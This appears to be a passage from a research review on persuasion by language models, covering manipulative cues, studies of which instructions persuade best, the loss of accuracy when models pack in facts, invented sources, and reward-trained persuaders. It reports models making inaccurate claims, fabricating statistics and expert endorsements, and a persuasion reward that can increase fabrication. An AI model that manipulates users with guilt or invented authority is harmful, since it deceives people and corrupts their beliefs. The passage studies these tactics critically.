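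More frequent manipulation did not clearly make the models more persuasive. On public policy, the two chat conditions changed beliefs and behaviour about equally, although replies with a manipulative cue were more than three times as common in one as in the other. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those that maligned others or cast doubt on people's sources. These are correlations, and a model may use guilt mainly on people who are already resisting. But if guilt and fear don't help, a model trained only on whether it persuades people might stop using them even without a rule against them.

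Companion chatbots would be a harder test, because emotional pressure may be more profitable there than in a debate about high-speed rail. A company that profits from long conversations gains if guilt keeps a user from leaving. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health as settings for future research. Their rates for public policy are weak evidence of how often a chatbot that plays a friend or partner would use guilt.

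### Facts worked better than social norms

The largest test of persuasion techniques did nothing to discourage models from persuading people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, covering 707 political issues, in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

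Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. A model's effect is the difference between its participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. The "norms" instruction was to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with the position, which is very close to social proof. The "information" instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence.

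The table compares each instruction with the basic one, using Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement. A claim here is a statement that a fact-checker could check.

| Instruction | Effect in points, all experiments | Effect in points, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
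| Parliamentary debate style | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Listening first ("deep canvassing") | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Models with the basic instruction moved people by 8.34 points. Telling models to use norms, or social proof, left the overall effect about the same, while the information instruction raised it to 10.60 points.

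Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, though with only eight instructions its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The result held when the researchers used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims.

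The norms instruction doesn't fit this explanation well. In the third experiment, it led models to make 7.6 more claims per conversation than the basic instruction did. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The other three claim-heavy instructions were also less persuasive than the formula predicts, but all of them were more persuasive than the basic one. Many of the additional claims under the norms instruction were presumably about how many people support a policy. A statement that 60% of voters want a new railway is as checkable as a statement about its cost, but it may do much less to change a sceptic's mind, so the type of claim probably matters as well as the number.

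None of the eight instructions asked specifically for appeals to experts. A model told to supply facts may well attribute them to ministries and universities, but the count doesn't separate statistics with a named source from those without one. These experiments therefore provide good evidence that social proof gives models little advantage in political argument, but almost no evidence about whether appeals to authority do.

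Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it produces so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. That result fits the suggestion but doesn't by itself show that the AI was more persuasive because of the number of facts it gave.

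### The cost in accuracy

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It scored 81% of the claims above 50 out of 100, the threshold for counting as accurate. In the third experiment, the instruction to supply information lowered the share of accurate claims for every model.

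| Model | Accurate claims, information instruction | Accurate claims, other instructions | Claims per conversation, information instruction | Claims per conversation, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84% | 90% | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% | 22.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% | 27.8 | 9.4 |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% | 35.3 | 13.0 |

The percentages understate the increase in inaccurate claims because the total number of claims also rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the percentages and claim counts together imply roughly two inaccurate claims in an ordinary persuasive conversation and more than ten in one with the information instruction.

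False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than with the standard information instruction. They took this as some evidence that the errors were a by-product.

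The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models with the information instruction made about nine claims per conversation in that experiment, so the difference was perhaps one extra inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. We can't infer from this test how well large-scale fabrication would work.

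### Invented sources

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) studied invented evidence more directly, by having 33 people debate a language model that used personalised arguments, fabricated statistics or both. When the model used both, it was more persuasive in live debate than fixed arguments written by humans. But the study can't reliably estimate how much the fabricated statistics contributed, because it had so few participants and the model also tailored its arguments and responded to each person.

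Invented support works only because real support is informative. Suppose experts endorse 90% of true claims in some field and 10% of false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, hearing that experts endorse it should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. Now suppose a model adds an endorsement to a fraction q of its claims without checking anything, and reports the experts' real views on the rest. The probability that an endorsed claim is true becomes:

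(0.9 + 0.1q)/(1 + q)

This is 77% if q is 20%, 63% if q is 50%, and back to 50% if the model always invents an endorsement. An endorsement then carries no information, but a reader who doesn't know the model invents them will still be 90% confident. An invented endorsement looks like a real one but doesn't reflect the expert judgement that would justify deferring to it.

The same applies to invented majorities and data, but much less to reasoning. If a chatbot explains that dust on a sensor delays a smoke alarm, the reader can judge whether that makes sense, whoever thought of it. If the chatbot attributes the advice to an invented Fire Safety Agency, the reader has to trust that the agency exists and gave it. A coder would mark the sentence as an appeal to authority whether or not the agency was real, so researchers who count persuasive techniques would also need to check sources to tell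 whether a model that cites many experts is careful or dishonest.

### What a reward for persuasion selects

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways, besides instructions, to make models more persuasive. They trained open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, which improved accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not reliably increase persuasion. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw the one the reward model scored highest.

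The reward model increased the open models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points. It raised the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already tuned gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were similar, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

Unlike training that changes the chat model itself, using a reward model to choose between its replies can't create a habit, but it can make an existing one much more common. If each of 12 independent candidates has probability p of citing an expert, at least one will do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹². A reward model that always preferred such replies would therefore raise the share citing an expert from 20% to 93%, but from 1% to only 11%.

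The reward model favoured replies with more facts, adding 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models and reducing the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But at 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. This estimate is rough because the per-claim figure comes from a comparison of instructions. It suggests that the reward model mostly selected replies for something other than the number of claims, such as more relevant facts, clearer reasoning or named experts, though nobody seems to have counted which.

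A change that OpenAI made for its own reasons had a larger effect on the number of claims. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size but to differ in their later training. With instructions other than the information one, the newer version made more than three times as many claims and was 3.3 points more persuasive. By the same rough estimate, the additional claims account for about 1.9 of those points. OpenAI's tuning can greatly change how many claims a model makes, whether or not the aim is to make it persuasive.

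Cheng and You trained a model to persuade by updating its weights. Their framework in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* comes from Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of working, and a patient will accept it only if that chance is at least 50%. An adviser who knows whether it will work recommends it every time it will, and three times in seven when it won't. Each recommendation then makes the patient exactly 50% confident, so the patient accepts 60% of the time, compared with 30% under full disclosure and zero with no information.

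The patient in this theory knows how often the adviser recommends useless treatments. That knowledge keeps beliefs honest on average, in the sense that the patient's expected confidence after hearing the adviser equals the original 30%. Cheng and You replaced both people with language models and rewarded the persuader for moving the listener's stance:

reward = v(a) − v₀

Here v(a) is the value to the persuader when the listener takes stance a, and v₀ is the value to the persuader if it had sent no message. The true state of the world doesn't affect v(a). If the listening model can't tell how often the persuader misleads it, a convincing false claim gets as much reward as a true one. Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment shows that this kind of reward can increase fabrication.

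After this training, a Llama model with three billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained against. This makes it less likely that the model had just learned to exploit one listener's quirks. But all the listeners were language models, which may share quirks. If these listeners defer to experts as readily as the models that Bajaj and Tiganj tested, a persuader could learn to cite experts because its audience is a model.

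Cheng and You's persuaders favoured evidence, credibility and impact. This fits the information instruction's success with people, and the rise in logical appeals when models in the everyday-advice audit were told to persuade. But it doesn't show that the reward produced the preference, because models already favour evidence and reasoning in many tasks without such training. To test that, researchers would have to count the techniques in the same model before and after training, with a separate category for social proof.

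On current evidence, rewarding a model for persuading people about politics would probably make it pack more factual claims into its replies, but there is little reason to expect it to use more social proof. Whether it would appeal to authority more often is an open question. Hackenburg and colleagues' method would allow an unusually well-controlled test, because every turn produced one chosen reply and at least 11 rejected ones, all written by the same model for the same person at the same point in the conversation. If the chosen replies cite experts more often than rejected replies with the same number of claims, the reward favours authority itself or something that regularly accompanies it.
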